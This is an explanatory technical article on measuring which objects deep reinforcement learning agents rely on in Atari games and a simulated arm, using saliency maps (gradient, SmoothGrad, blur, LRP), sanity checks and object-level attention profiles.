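# Saliency-based attention profiles as a diagnostic for deep reinforcement learning agents

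## What a reward curve shows and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers usually judge such an agent by its reward curve, a plot of its average score against the amount of training. The curve shows whether the agent is improving and how fast, but not which parts of the input the network relies on. Two agents with the same curve can rely on quite different parts.

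An attention profile is an attempt to measure that reliance. It starts from a saliency map, which scores each pixel (or other input) by its estimated influence on the network's output. Researchers add up the scores within each named object, such as a ball or a paddle, and average the totals over many inputs to get one number per object. They can compare these numbers between agents or track them through training alongside the reward curve.

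### The learning loop and the reward curve

At each time step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a reward and the next observation. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses "state" for the full situation and "observation" for partial information about it. A single Atari screen is an observation in this sense because it shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

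The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from the present moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the expected return from that state. An action value is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state.

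Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) plotted an early example of a reward curve in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At regular points in training, they let the current network play for 10,000 steps, with 5% of its moves random, and plotted the average total reward per episode (one game from start to finish). The curves were very noisy because a small change to the network's weights can send the agent into quite different parts of the game, which makes the score jump. They also plotted the network's predictions of future reward on a fixed set of screens. These predictions rose much more smoothly, but they don't measure the reward the agent earns.

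Even as a measure of performance, the curve needs interpretation, because algorithms can rank differently depending on which part of training is counted. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games in two ways. On average reward over the whole of training, the paper's own algorithm, PPO, won 30 games and ACER won 18. On average reward over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. The first measure favours fast learning and the second favours a good final result, but neither shows how the agent plays.

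### Four algorithms and the network they share

Of the four standard algorithms that recur in work on attention profiles, A2C and PPO learn a policy directly from fresh experience. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a synchronous version of A3C, which *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced. One output of the network, the actor, gives the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. Many copies of the game run in parallel to supply varied experience. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also has an actor and a critic, but it trains on each batch of experience several times. To keep the policy from shifting too far on one batch, its training objective stops improving once an action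 has become, for example, 20% more likely than before.

DQN (deep Q-network) and QR-DQN instead estimate the value of each available action and normally take the action with the highest value. Both keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so a single event can affect many updates long after it happened. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which estimates the spread of possible returns for each action as a set of equally likely values. It can therefore distinguish a safe move from a gamble with the same average return, although it still chooses by the average.

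The usual Atari input is the same for all four. Preprocessing converts the console's 210 by 160 colour frames to grey, reduces them to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the four most recent ones, which gives the network some information about motion. Each decision starts from 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. These steps limit what an agent can rely on. Two colours of equal brightness look identical after the conversion to grey. The agent also receives only every fourth frame or so. Mnih and colleagues found in 2013 that this interval made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible because of the rate at which the lasers blink, so they used every third frame for that game.

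A convolutional network then processes the stack. Its first layers slide small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern, and later layers combine the responses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with three convolutional layers of 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 units. The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 fully connected units. The 512-unit layer is the last one before the outputs, which are a policy and a value estimate for A2C and PPO, one number per action for DQN, and a set of numbers per action for QR-DQN.

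Beylier and colleagues take their measurements at this last hidden layer. It has the same size and position under all four algorithms and comes immediately before the choice of action. In A2C and PPO, however, both the actor and the critic use it.

### Equal scores from different cues

In an invented game, each apple falls down one of ten columns and the player moves a basket to catch it. While an apple falls, a small lamp at the top of the screen lights up above its column. Two agents train on this game, and each learns to catch 95 apples out of 100. Their reward curves are identical, even though the first agent steers by the apple and the second by the lamp.

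The designer now releases a version without the lamp. The first agent still catches about 95. The second relied only on the lamp, so if its basket ends up in an arbitrary column, it will catch about 10. The training scores could not have shown this difference, because the lamp and the apple always indicated the same column during training, and following either one earned the same reward. More training on the same game would not have helped, for the same reason. The lamp is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts reward in training but is not what the task is about.

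A Pong agent can score well by relying on the position of the opponent's paddle. The computer opponent follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay, so the two positions correlate at above 99%. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes this reliance in agents designed to be readable, which choose actions with a decision tree based on quantities such as the distance between two objects. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, ordinary deep agents that had scored well fell to the level of random play.

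Hiding the opponent's paddle still leaves enough information to play well. Delfosse and colleagues trained readable agents with the opponent removed from their inputs, and those agents played well in both versions of the game. The high-scoring agents had instead learned to depend on the paddle.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such failures on a larger scale. Their HackAtari suite alters games by writing to the console's memory, mostly in ways that make them easier. One variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. Across 17 games, every algorithm they tested scored lower overall on the altered versions. They also recruited ordinary players for 15 games, with one variation per game, and gave them 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original. Human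 scores rose on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, the deep agent that held up best, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

The choice of easier variations matters because a failure on a harder game may reflect only the added difficulty. The 15 games are not a random sample, because Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents did badly and they expected people to do well. The counts therefore do not indicate how common such failures are in general. A drop in score also does not identify the cue responsible. An agent that fails when the cars stop may have depended on their movement, or its network may respond erratically to a screen unlike any in its training. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs evidence about which inputs influence the network.

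### What "attention" means here

A saliency map provides evidence of this kind for one input at a time. Some methods blur or mask a patch of the image and measure how much the output changes, while others trace the output back through the network to the pixels. Attention here means the share of saliency that falls on an item. In the apple game, the first agent's attention profile might be 70% apple, 25% basket and 5% lamp, and the second agent's might be 5% apple, 25% basket and 70% lamp. For a simulated body, the items can be whole channels of input, such as vision and proprioception (the sense of the body's own position and movement). Beylier and colleagues call their version the hierarchical attention profile, or h-profile.

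The word "attention" has a different meaning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention layers compute weights that the network uses to combine information from different parts of the input. The Atari network described above has no such layers. A researcher computes its saliency from outside the network, and doing so does not affect how the agent plays.

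Saliency-based attention differs from human gaze. An eye tracker records where a person is looking, and people see sharply in only a small area at a time. The network receives all 28,224 input numbers at every decision. High attention to the ball means only that the ball's pixels had a large estimated influence on the network's output.

That estimate does not prove that the agent uses the ball as an observer would assume. Saliency maps of deep agents playing Pong had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. The maps gave no indication that play would collapse when Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle.

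### From heatmaps to attention trajectories

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues systematically applied saliency maps to Atari agents. They objected that judging agents by reward curves treats them as black boxes, and instead laid heatmaps over single frames and whole videos of play. In their clearest test, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make. One group of agents trained with these hints, and a control group trained with random values in the same place. All the agents reached average scores at or above human baselines. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them.

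The experimenters planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew the right answer, which makes this good evidence that a saliency map can reveal reliance on a cue. Their accounts of agents without hints are less well supported because they rest on the experimenters' own inspection of the videos. They also found that the regions most salient to the actor were generally very different from those most salient to the critic, so a measurement from a layer that serves both may blend two patterns.

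Researchers then moved from inspecting saliency maps to measuring them. According to Beylier and colleagues, Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019 measured how much relevance DQN agents gave to objects in Breakout during training, and linked the emergence of a strategy to network depth and replay memory size. In 2021, Guo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of PPO agents with records of human gaze on Atari games. The maps became more similar to the gaze records during training, and greater similarity was associated with better scores.

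In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) then turned the counting into a measure that researchers can repeat as an agent trains. They applied it to A2C agents on three versions of Pong with different balls and rewards. One metric measured attention on each object, and a second measured attention on combinations of objects, such as the ball and the agent's paddle. A separate behavioural test checked whether the agents preferred to play the ball that received more attention.

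The attention-trajectory framework, which Beylier, Selder and colleagues first published in November 2025 and have since revised, extends this work to four algorithms, four Atari games and a simulated human arm. An attention trajectory is the profile measured again and again over the course of training. The framework has five parts:

- Quantification: adding up saliency over named objects or channels, so that the result is a set of numbers and not a picture open to interpretation.
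- Controlled comparison: measuring agents that differ in one chosen respect, such as the reward. Saliency methods can favour large or high-contrast objects, but this bias should affect both sides of the comparison in a similar way.
- Behavioural tests: checking whether a difference in attention goes with a difference in what the agents do, for example when the colour of an object changes.
- Tracking over training: repeating the measurement on the same fixed set of inputs, so that any change in the profile must come from a change in the network's weights.
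- Replication with other saliency methods: repeating the main results with three alternatives to layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Beylier and colleagues use by default. No saliency method has a known right answer to check against, and different methods can produce different maps of the same frame.

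## Computing saliency maps and checking the method

Every saliency map describes how one quantity inside a network, called the map's target, depends on a particular input. The target might be the score of the chosen action or the activity of a hidden layer. Alongside layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Beylier and colleagues use the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a method that blurs parts of the screen.

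### Gradients, with and without noise

The gradient method scores each pixel by how fast the target y changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay fixed:

S(x) = ∂y/∂x

The function y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ has the gradient (3, −2) at every input, but the gradient of a deep network changes with the input. The hidden units of the Atari network output zero whenever their summed input is negative (the ReLU rule), so the network acts as a different linear function in each of many small regions of input space. The gradient jumps at the borders between these regions, so the resulting maps look grainy.

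SmoothGrad reduces the graininess by averaging. It adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, and repeats this N times:

S(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∂y/∂x, evaluated at x + εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Beylier and colleagues use 20 noisy copies and σ = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is typically a tenth of the difference between black and white. SmoothGrad would have no effect on a linear function, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

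They apply the formula to the last hidden layer, which gives 512 gradients for each input, one per unit. They take the absolute value of the final map and normalise it, but do not state how they combine the 512 gradients into one map. If the software adds the gradients, a pixel that excites one unit and inhibits another can score near zero, whereas the same pixel scores high if the software takes absolute values before adding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of saliency methods to unstated choices about how a study computes its scores.

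### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues objected that the gradient can describe changes with no physical meaning, because a small step in its direction usually leads to an image that the game could never show. Their own method makes a change that is easier to interpret. For each location (i, j) on the screen I, it works as follows:

1. Blur the whole frame with a Gaussian filter of width 3 pixels. The result is A.
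2. Make a bell-shaped mask M that peaks at (i, j) and has a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
3. Blend the two frames: I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M. The new frame is blurry around (i, j) and sharp elsewhere.
4. Run the network on both frames and compute S(i, j) = ½ ‖y(I) − y(I′)‖².

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so step 4 adds up the squared changes in all the numbers that make up the target. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because covering a region with a grey square adds edges and a colour that the network may react to, whereas blurring the ball in Pong only makes its position less certain. The formula blurs only the latest frame. Earlier frames still show where the ball was a moment before, so the score may understate how much the network relies on an object.

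### Dividing up relevance

LRP starts with the value of the target and passes it back towards the pixels, one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance R_j among the units i that feed into it, in proportion to some measure q_ij of their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) · R_j

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The choice of q is the propagation rule. Under the alpha-beta rule, the contribution of unit i is its activation times its weight, a_i·w_ij, and the rule treats positive contributions (⁺) and negative ones (⁻) separately:

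R_i = Σ_j [α · (a_i w_ij)⁺ / Σ_i′ (a_i′ w_i′j)⁺ − β · (a_i w_ij)⁻ / Σ_i′ (a_i′ w_i′j)⁻] · R_j

Setting α − β = 1 keeps the total constant. For the Atari games and their custom Pong, Beylier and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0, because pixel values and activations there are never negative. For the simulated arm, whose inputs can be negative, they use α = 2 and β = 1. The first layer, next to the pixels, has its own rule in all their experiments. This squared-weight rule looks only at the weights:

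R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²) · R_j

As an example of one step, suppose four inputs with values 2, 1, 1 and 0 feed a single unit through weights 1, 3, −2 and 2. Their contributions are 2, 3, −2 and 0, so the unit's activation is 3, which is also the relevance to divide among the inputs. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive contributions count. They sum to 5, so the first input receives 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 and the second receives 3 × 3/5 = 1.8.

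| Input value | Weight | Contribution | Gradient | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.50 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −3.0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Each of the last three columns adds up to 3, apart from rounding. The third input lowers the unit's activation by 2, yet it receives no relevance with α = 1 and β = 0. An object that matters because it counts against an action can therefore be missing from the map. The fourth input is like a black pixel. It receives relevance from the gradient and the squared-weight rule but not from the alpha-beta rule.

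In the Atari profiles, LRP runs in two passes. The first carries relevance from the outputs to the last hidden layer. The second carries it from each of the most relevant hidden units down to the pixels, and a weighted sum combines the resulting maps. Each unit divides its relevance in the same proportions regardless of the amount, so keeping every hidden unit would give the same map as a single pass from the outputs to the pixels.

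### How the target changes the answer

Suppose a DQN agent values two actions at 10 and 9 and takes the first. Blurring the score display lowers the values to 6 and 5, while blurring the ball changes them to 9 and 10. If saliency is measured by the drop in the chosen action's value, the display scores 4 and the ball 1. If it is measured over all outputs, as in the squared formula above, they score 16 and 1. But only blurring the ball changes the agent's move. A map based on the gap between the two values would give the display a score of zero.

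Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a DQN's output combines how good the situation is with how much better one action is than the others. They compared five perturbation methods, one of which, SARFA, measures changes specific to the chosen action. The in-game score helps show how well the game is going but is little help in choosing the next move. None of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score as relevant, while the other methods regularly highlighted it.

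Another example is the difference Greydanus and colleagues found between actor and critic maps. In Breakout, the actor's map of a trained agent centred on the ball and paddle. The critic's map highlighted a corner of the brick wall where the agent was digging a tunnel, which lets the ball bounce behind the wall and earn points quickly.

Beylier and colleagues compute their gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps from the activations of the last hidden layer, which do not depend on the output weights. A hidden unit that reacts strongly to the score display therefore contributes fully to these maps, even if its output weight is near zero. The LRP maps in the same study start from the outputs, so the output weights do affect them, though the choice of LRP rule limits how much.

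### Cost and sharpness

A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and SmoothGrad with 20 copies takes 20 of each. An LRP pass takes about as much computation as a gradient pass, but the two-pass procedure repeats it for every hidden unit it keeps. The blur method needs a separate forward pass for every location it tests. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction on an 80 by 80 frame, so each map took 256 passes. Using the blur method on a single graphics card, Huber and colleagues measured 22.8 seconds per map with a blur radius of 1 pixel, 5.8 seconds with a radius of 2 and 0.3 seconds with a radius of 10. At 5.8 seconds per map, a profile averaged over 50 inputs takes almost five minutes, and an attention trajectory needs a new profile at every checkpoint.

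To compare sharpness, Beylier and colleagues added the background to the list of items and computed profiles for 50 agents on each of their three Pong games. LRP put most of its relevance on the objects, while the other three methods put more than 60% on the background. They took this as support for using LRP as their main method.

Some of this difference follows from the formulas. The blur mask has a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so a blur centred on empty background also blurs a ball several pixels away, and the method attributes the effect to the background location. The gradient gives black pixels a score whenever they have a nonzero weight. LRP assigns no relevance to inactive units above the first layer.

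A sharp saliency map is not necessarily faithful to the network. A program that marked every object and left the background blank would produce sharper maps than LRP without using the network. Saliency on the background is also not always an error. If a Pong agent would move when a bright dot appeared in an empty part of the screen, because the dot looks like a ball, then the agent is sensitive to those background pixels.

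### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map describing what a network has learned should, at a minimum, change when the learning is removed. Their parameter randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputes the map at each stage. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend much on the replaced weights.

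They ran the test on image classifiers, including a large network that they randomised in 17 stages. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed almost the same. (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf later confirmed that a bug had kept these maps identical in the early layers, but they also found that randomising the last layer did not change the maps.) Two methods that multiply the gradient by the input fell in between. Randomisation scrambled the signs of their scores, but the outline of a bird remained visible. Absolute-value maps hide these sign changes. SmoothGrad passed, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that its map of the bird turned into a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

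Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why outlines appear in the saliency maps of untrained networks. It has one random 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU, and a sum over the whole image, so the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge visible in the map.

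This matters for Atari because the screen often consists of a few bright shapes on a flat background, where nearly every edge belongs to an object. An untrained network can produce a map that highlights the ball and paddles. Beylier and colleagues saw this kind of effect in their custom Pong, where doubling the size of the ball substantially increased its share of attention before any training.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that comparing maps from a trained network and a random one can fail a saliency method unfairly. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each image, so the trained network's map should highlight it, and the random network's map may do so too. Similar maps are then weak evidence against the method.

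Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, each image held a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In a second task, each image combined two photographs, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for random networks. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed here, although it had failed the original test. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

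Their tasks suit attention profiles better than the original test does, because a profile has to show which of several objects the network relies on. Greydanus and colleagues ran a similar check with a known answer by planting hint pixels in Atari frames, but it supports only the blur method.

The test's similarity measure is another weak point. Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), reported that both made the test more reliable, and described them in full in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT averages over several noisy samples, so random speckle in a map affects the result less. Efficient MPRT replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison of two maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once the network is fully random.

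### The LRP rule behind the Atari profiles

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested the alpha-beta rule, which Adebayo and colleagues had not. They showed that with α = 1 and β = 0, the later layers of a network lose their influence on the map. This is the most serious known objection to LRP with these settings.

Because the rule assigns only positive shares of relevance, the starting point matters less with each layer. Suppose each layer has two units. The left unit sends 80% of its relevance to the left unit below and 20% to the right one. The right unit sends 30% to the left and 70% to the right. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, the split one layer down is 80 to 20. If it all starts at the right unit, the split is 30 to 70. After a second layer with the same shares, the splits are 70 to 30 and 45 to 55. After five layers, they are about 61 to 39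 and 58 to 42, so the starting point hardly matters. The splits converge because each layer takes weighted averages, whereas negative shares could keep them apart.

Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern at a different scale. The proof excludes some special cases, such as units that draw on entirely separate inputs. Convolutional layers partly fit this exception because filters at distant positions cover different pixels, so convergence there is slower and more local. The squared-weight rule does not prevent convergence, since it also gives only positive shares.

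Their experiments agreed with the theory. On VGG-16, a large image classifier, this form of LRP gave practically the same map for the outputs "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Maps also stayed similar when Sixt and colleagues randomised the later layers, including some convolutional ones. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, the setting used for the simulated arm, converged as well. Neither the plain gradient nor methods that only change the input have this problem.

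They also tested a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, only one convolutional layer more than the Atari network. They started LRP from two random patterns of relevance at the top and compared the results lower down. The median cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was above 0.999999. In the convolutional layers, they made this comparison separately at each image location, so it shows that the later layers could not change the pattern within a location. Those layers might still have shifted relevance between locations, for instance from the ball to the bricks, which would change an object profile. The VGG-16 results concern whole maps and leave less room for such shifts, but VGG-16 is much deeper than the Atari network.

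The size of the effect in the Atari profiles is therefore unknown. Beylier and colleagues cite the randomisation test and its critics, but they don't report running the test and don't cite Sixt and colleagues. The test would take little compute. It would involve replacing a trained agent's output weights with random ones and comparing the profiles before and after. If convergence is strong, the two profiles will be almost identical and will mainly describe what the early filters respond to.

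Such maps can still be useful despite the findings of *When Explanations Lie*. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that methods of this family often give nearly identical maps after randomisation, but notes that they have also exposed false cues. It proposes that the maps represent the input information that goes into a decision rather than how much each input matters. If that is right, the percentages are the weak point of an LRP profile, because they are calculated as if the map's values measured importance.

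### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied these tests to reinforcement learning. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout and evaluated five perturbation methods, including the blur method, on 1,000 screens per game. The study did not cover gradients or LRP.

In the randomisation test, most of the methods depended clearly on the trained weights. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed relatively little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer. To find out why, they altered one part of the method at a time. Covering the patch in black instead of blurring it made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all outputs together greatly increased the dependence on the weights. The version that Beylier and colleagues use for replication sums changes over all 512 hidden units, so the output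 layer has no effect on it.

The second test measured faithfulness more directly. It starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time (about 1.2% of the screen), beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the network's output for the originally chosen action is recorded. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. Huber and colleagues measured both the raw action value and the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. These are their average results when the covering was black:

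| Game | Output | Blur | Black patch | SARFA | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Action value | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Advantage | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | Action value | 0.58 | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |

With a black covering, the black-patch method did best on action values and SARFA did best on advantages, which fits the difference in their targets. But both methods had also used black patches to compute their maps. When the covering was random noise, their results fell to about the level of random maps or lower. The blur method beat random maps in all eight comparisons with a black covering (four games, two outputs), though often narrowly, and in only three of eight with random noise. Results also varied widely from screen to screen. No method did well on every measure, even though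 Huber and colleagues had first tried 4,918 parameter settings to give each method a fair chance.

A perturbation map therefore describes sensitivity to one kind of change. An agent may play well when the ball is blurred but badly when it is missing, so two perturbation methods can produce different maps for the same agent without either being wrong.

### Tracking over training and agreement between methods

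As one of two safeguards against such problems, Beylier and colleagues track the profile on a fixed set of inputs, so that a method's bias toward edges or large objects cannot by itself explain a later rise in the bricks' share of the profile in Breakout.

This does not remove the objection from *When Explanations Lie*. Training changes all the layers together, so an LRP profile could move only because the early filters have changed. If those filters became more responsive to bricks while the output layer gave their signals little weight, the trajectory would still rise.

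The other safeguard is replication across saliency methods. The strong focus of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks appeared with all four. This is better evidence than any single map, because the gradient and blur methods don't share the flaw that Sixt and colleagues found in LRP. The methods agree more on the general pattern than on the amounts. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did, perhaps because its noisier maps spread saliency from the ball and the score display into the brick area. In the custom Pong games, the three alternatives to LRP put more attention on the agent's displayed score than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suspect that saliency spills over from the paddle when it is near the top of the screen. Attention shares from different methods therefore cannot be compared with each other.

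Agreement between the methods also doesn't rule out errors they share. The three alternatives all describe the last hidden layer and ignore the output weights, while LRP includes those weights but applies a rule that may nearly cancel their effect. So the four methods give good evidence that the hidden layers of DQN and A2C agents respond differently to bricks. Experiments that change the game are needed to test whether the bricks also determine the agent's moves.

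## Turning saliency maps into a profile over objects

An attention profile reduces the 28,224 scores of an Atari saliency map to about five numbers, one per object. The profile depends on how researchers choose and label the objects, which images they use and how they add up the scores. Some of these choices determine which object scores highest.

### Choosing and labelling the objects

Beylier and colleagues use a short list for each environment:

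| Environment | Objects |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Ball, agent's paddle, bricks, agent's score |
| Pong | Ball, both paddles, both scores |
| Space Invaders | Agent, hiding spots, shots, aliens, agent's score |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Agent, ghosts, lives, fruits, agent's score |
| Custom Pong | One or two balls, both paddles, both scores |
| Simulated arm | Vision and proprioception, or finer parts such as the buttons and single joint angles |

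A profile covers only the objects on the list. The list for Ms. Pac-Man omits the pellets, although eating them is the player's basic way of scoring.

For Breakout, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, instead tracked the ball, the paddle and the "tunnel", which they defined as the part of the leftmost and rightmost brick columns that the agent has already cleared. The tunnel is empty space, but it is central to the strategy of sending the ball behind the wall. If an object list includes the remaining bricks but not the gaps, relevance on the tunnel counts as background and is left out of the profile.

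Once the list is fixed, each pixel needs a label. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides two ways to locate objects in Atari games, one of which uses colour, because most objects have a few fixed colours. When two objects share a colour, this method tells them apart by position. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, but only the paddle appears between the white lines.

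The other method reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what the bytes mean, Delfosse and colleagues had people, random agents and DQN agents play while the colour method tracked the objects. They looked for correlations between each byte and the objects' positions, and changed single bytes to see what moved on the screen. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours. At publication, the colour method covered 46 games and the memory method 44.

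Speed matters less for a profile, which needs only a small set of labelled images. The memory method keeps track of objects that are temporarily invisible, such as a blinking ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, so the profile would count relevance on empty maze as relevance on the ghost. The colour method avoids this error because it finds only objects that are visible on the screen.

The two methods agree well but not pixel for pixel. Delfosse and colleagues measured the agreement with the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections. Across seven games, the memory method averaged 94% against the colour method. They counted an object as found if the centres given by the two methods were within 5 pixels of each other. That is accurate enough to give an agent the positions of objects, but a position off by 5 pixels would miss a small ball entirely.

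Both methods also return boxes rather than outlines. *Analyzing Classifiers (2015)* measured relevance inside and outside boxes on photographs, and notes that a box around a slim, slanted object, such as a climbing aeroplane, also contains a lot of background. This is less of a problem in Atari games because their shapes are blocky.

Simulators can supply exact labels. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI (2020)* describes a simple method for computer-generated scenes: render each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for each object, so that a pixel's colour shows which object it belongs to. MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the arm tasks, also provides labels at several levels of detail.

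Labelling is harder without access to the game's internals. Some of the work that Saulières surveys found objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the screen to find a match. Someone still has to supply the pictures. SPACE and SPOC, two neural methods that learn to find objects without labels, averaged F1 scores of 31% and 77% on the same seven games. SPOC slightly outperformed the memory method on Ms. Pac-Man but scored only 40% on Tennis, and SPACE scored 11% on Pong. Objects only a few pixels wide remain difficult for such networks to detect.

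Beylier and colleagues suggest that labels could in future come from SAM (Segment Anything), a general-purpose model that outlines the objects in an image. SAM would replace boxes with outlines, but a researcher would still have to name each outline and match it from frame to frame. The Tennis and Pong results are a reason to check small objects by hand first.

### Choosing the images

The h-profile averages over 50 images, and each must meet two conditions. Every listed object must be present, because an absent object would score zero for reasons unrelated to the agent. No two objects may overlap, because a shared pixel could not be assigned to either. In their 2024 study, Beylier and colleagues let an agent play ten episodes, removed the frames that failed either condition and sampled 150 of the rest. They labelled all four frames of each stack, so the ball's entry covers its current position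 and its three earlier ones.

These rules leave out some important moments. In Space Invaders, a frame with no shot in flight does not qualify. In Breakout and Pong, the overlap rule removes frames in which the ball is on the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues observed that early in a game, a trained Breakout agent's relevance was almost entirely on the ball. The paddle received strong relevance only briefly, when the ball was close and coming down. They also found that the values of the available actions usually differ little until a falling ball reaches the height at which the agent must act. Frames just before contact can still qualify, but the overlap rule removes part of the short stretch of play that the paddle's share comes from.

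Lapuschkin and colleagues excluded individual objects from their measurements rather than whole frames. They recorded 2,000 frames of play by a fully trained network and used 500 from early in the game and 500 from late. They measured the ball only when it was below the bricks, and the paddle only when its region did not overlap the ball's. A frame with the ball among the bricks therefore still counted towards the paddle and the tunnel. As a result, the numbers for different objects come from different sets of frames, which makes them harder to compare.

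Averaging can also hide a cue that matters only occasionally. Suppose an agent ignores the score display in 49 images, but the display receives 80% of the relevance in the fiftieth because the game is about to end. If all images count equally, the display's entry in the profile would be 1.6%. A researcher who suspects such a cue needs a separate set of images from situations where it should matter.

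### From hidden units to one number per object

After the first of the two LRP passes, Beylier and colleagues rank the units of the last hidden layer by relevance. For each image, they keep the smallest set of units that accounts for at least 90% of the total relevance. Dropping the remaining units saves time and is meant to reduce noise.

The second pass starts from each selected unit with a relevance of 1. The formula for the h-profile then combines the two passes:

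h(o) = (1/N) · Σ_x Σ_{k∈S} R_k(x) · R_o^k(x)

R_o^k(x) = Σ_{p∈P_o} R_p^k(x)

The symbols have these meanings:

- o is an object, such as the ball, and P_o is the set of input pixels with that label.
- x is one of the N images, and N is normally 50.
- k is a hidden unit, and S is the set of units selected for image x.
- R_k(x) is the relevance of unit k to the network's output.
- R_p^k(x) is the relevance of pixel p to unit k. For each unit, these values add up to 1 over the whole input.
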